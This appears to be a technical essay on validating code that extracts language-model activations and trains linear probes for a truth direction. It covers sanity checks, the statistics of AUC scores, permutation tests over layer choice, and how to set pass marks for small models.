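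The test becomes stricter if every sentence ends with the same period token and the code reads the activation there. At layer 0, the AUC must be exactly 0.5 in a Llama or Qwen model. A few layers later, it should be close to 1, because attention has brought information from the sentence to the period. If the code reads the last word by mistake, the AUC at layer 0 will be well above 0.5.

Ghosh and colleagues use a looser form of this check, requiring the AUC at the embedding layer to be within 0.10 of chance. They excluded the hardest mathematics questions for the Qwen2.5-7B base model because the AUC there was 0.634.

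A developer can also test for language and truth in a single extraction run, using English and French statements about cities, half of them true in each language. Each statement is labeled for both language and truth. If the language probe is nearly perfect but the truth probe is at chance on the English statements, the code has extracted activations that depend on the right sentences. The remaining explanations are an error in the truth labels, an unsuitable layer or token, or a model without a usable truth signal.

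Reblitz-Richardson used the same logic in an experiment that copied activations between prompts. Copying had an erratic effect on whether Llama-3.1-8B refused a request, which looked like a bug. The same operation had a consistent effect on the model's moral judgements, so the code worked. The refusals were erratic because the model already refused 83 to 100 percent of the time, which left little room for change.

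A probe can identify a text's language from activations at many layers and tokens, so a high score on this task doesn't show that the code reads the best layer and token for detecting truth.

### A larger model and a check of the facts

Running the truth test on a larger model shows whether the analysis can find a truth direction when there is a clear one. The larger model should have the same architecture as the small one, because a pass on a Llama model is little evidence that hooks for Gemma-2 work. For Llama-3.2-1B, a natural choice is Llama-3.1-8B, for which Bao and colleagues reported an AUC of 1.0 on statements about animal classes.

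If the larger model passes and the small one fails, the developer should still check for settings that fit only the larger model, such as layer numbers. One of Vicidomini's tools had one model's best layer written into its code, so it mislabelled the best layer in three other models and printed a false conclusion about one of them. This was the third time an automatic conclusion in his project had not matched the measurements, so his released tools now print only the measurements.

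Next, the developer should check whether the small model knows the facts, by asking it to continue prompts such as "The city of Paris is in". Vicidomini recommends this check before any study of activations. In his example, Qwen2.5-1.5B was given a reasoning task about invented objects, in which one is heavier than a second and the second is heavier than a third. The model produced multiple-choice questions or code instead of completing the conclusion. Activations from a task that a model can't do are mostly noise, which a researcher could mistake for a complicated representation.

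This check also detects trained weights that failed to load, because the model's continuations will be gibberish. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the know-rate is only a lower bound on how many of the facts the model knows. A more lenient version compares the probabilities of "France" and a wrong country after the same prompt.

If the model knows most of the facts, the truth test is worth running. It should use affirmative statements on one familiar topic, keep both members of each pair in the same split, and cover every layer. A logistic probe is safer than a difference-in-means direction, which did much worse on cities in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

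After thorough checks, a failed truth test is more likely to reflect the model or the statements than a fault in the code. Suppose, again as an illustration, that the earlier checks have lowered the probability of a serious fault from 0.20 to 0.02. If sound code fails the truth test 60 percent of the time, a failure raises that probability only to 0.03. Even if sound code fails just 5 percent of the time, the probability rises only to 0.28.

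### Sampling error and the choice of layer

A score can be low by chance, especially with few statements. A standard approximation for the variance of an AUC of A, with n true and n false statements, is

[A(1 − A) + (n − 1)(Q₁ + Q₂ − 2A²)] / n²

where Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). For an AUC of 0.70, it gives these values:

| Pairs | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
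| 45 | 0.055 | 0.59–0.81 |
| 250 | 0.023 | 0.65–0.75 |

With 45 pairs, a single run can't distinguish a weak signal of 0.60 from a fairly strong one of 0.80. The formula treats all statements as independent, but statements in the same pair are not, so resampling whole pairs gives a better estimate of the error.

Reblitz-Richardson recommends calculating how many examples an experiment needs before running it. At chance, the standard error of an AUC is roughly 0.41/√n for n pairs. An experiment has an 80 percent chance of detecting a signal at the usual 5 percent significance level if the expected AUC is about 2.8 standard errors above 0.5. That takes about 30 pairs for an AUC of 0.705, the single-axis score of Qwen2.5-0.5B on CounterFact, but almost 100 for OLMo-2-1B's 0.616. These figures assume that the developer chose the layer in advance.

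Ghosh and colleagues give an example of the problem with too little data. For the hardest mathematics questions in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a probe had an AUC of 0.708 on 16 questions and passed their criteria, but it had an AUC of 0.33 on 12 other questions at the same layer. If those 12 were split evenly between the classes, the standard error at chance would be about 0.17, so both scores are compatible with no signal. They also treat this result as noise.

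Searching for the best layer raises the score even when the labels are unrelated to the activations. Vicidomini's permutation test measures this effect by randomly swapping labels within pairs and repeating the search. With 45 pairs and Qwen2.5-1.5B, the best layer had an average AUC of 0.588 over 200 random runs, and 5 percent of the runs exceeded 0.664. The score with the original labels was 0.938, higher than in all 200 runs, which gives a p-value of 1/201.

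The test has to repeat the search over layers each time the labels are shuffled. With 45 pairs, an AUC of 0.64 at a layer chosen in advance would be about 2.3 standard errors above chance, which most researchers would call significant. But if 0.64 is the best result from 29 layers, it falls below the 5 percent threshold of 0.664, which is calculated by taking the best layer for each shuffle. A developer who shuffled the labels only at the best layer would conclude that the model has a truth signal when the data don't support it.

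The number of shuffles limits how small the p-value can be. Ghosh and colleagues used 20, so their p-value could be no lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. With 200 shuffles, five folds and 24 layers, a logistic probe needs 24,000 fits, though none of them requires running the language model again. Testing the single axis takes much less computation because swapping labels within pairs doesn't change the axis. The code computes it once per fold and layer, or 120 times, and repeats only the choice of sign and the scoring for each shuffle.

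Shuffled labels also help find bugs in the evaluation. If they produce an AUC of 0.9, the code is probably testing the probe on its own training data.

### The truth test as a graded check

The truth test is still worth keeping because it covers the whole procedure, from the dataset to the score. The exact identities don't involve real labels, and language is readable in places where truth isn't, so neither check can replace it. A pass remains strong evidence that the procedure works if the wording of the statements doesn't reveal the labels. The problem is applying one pass mark, taken from larger models, to every small model.

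Suppose that sound code, run on Qwen2.5-0.5B with 250 CounterFact pairs, scores 0.705 on average with a standard deviation of 0.04, which allows for sampling error and small differences in method. Suppose also that code with a serious fault scores 0.50 on average with a standard deviation of 0.026.

| Pass mark | Sound code fails | Faulty code fails | Probability of a fault after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
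| 0.80 | 99% | nearly 100% | 0.20 |
| 0.60 | 0.4% | nearly 100% | 0.98 |

The last column again starts from a probability of 0.20. With a pass mark of 0.80, almost all code fails, so a failure provides almost no information. The test is almost decisive on the same activations if the pass mark is 0.60. Code with a fault that removes only part of the signal could still score between the two averages, so the score itself is more useful than a pass or fail.

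The expected range should also have an upper limit. Reblitz-Richardson's check passed a ratio of 3.05 because it tested only for values that were too low, and a truth test with only a minimum score has the same weakness. An AUC of 0.95 on CounterFact in a 0.5B model would be far above the published result. It could mean that related statements ended up in both the training and test sets, or that the false statements differ in wording from the true ones.

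Published ranges for small models rest on very little evidence. Most of the CounterFact scores come from one researcher, and changing the probe or leaving out the final period can alter the result. A developer should therefore accept a wide range at first and treat a score just outside it as a reason to repeat the earlier checks.

Once a pipeline has passed those checks, its own score is a better reference than any published one. When Vicidomini extended his code to Gemma-2, he reran it on Qwen2.5-1.5B and reproduced his earlier results to three decimal places. His tools also compare stored directions only if the model, layer, number of pairs, sentence ending and random seed match.

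Using the test to check extraction code after a software update doesn't require a strong truth direction. If the AUC drops from 0.70 to 0.50 while the model, statements and settings stay the same, a weak direction can't explain the drop, because the direction was just as weak before the update.
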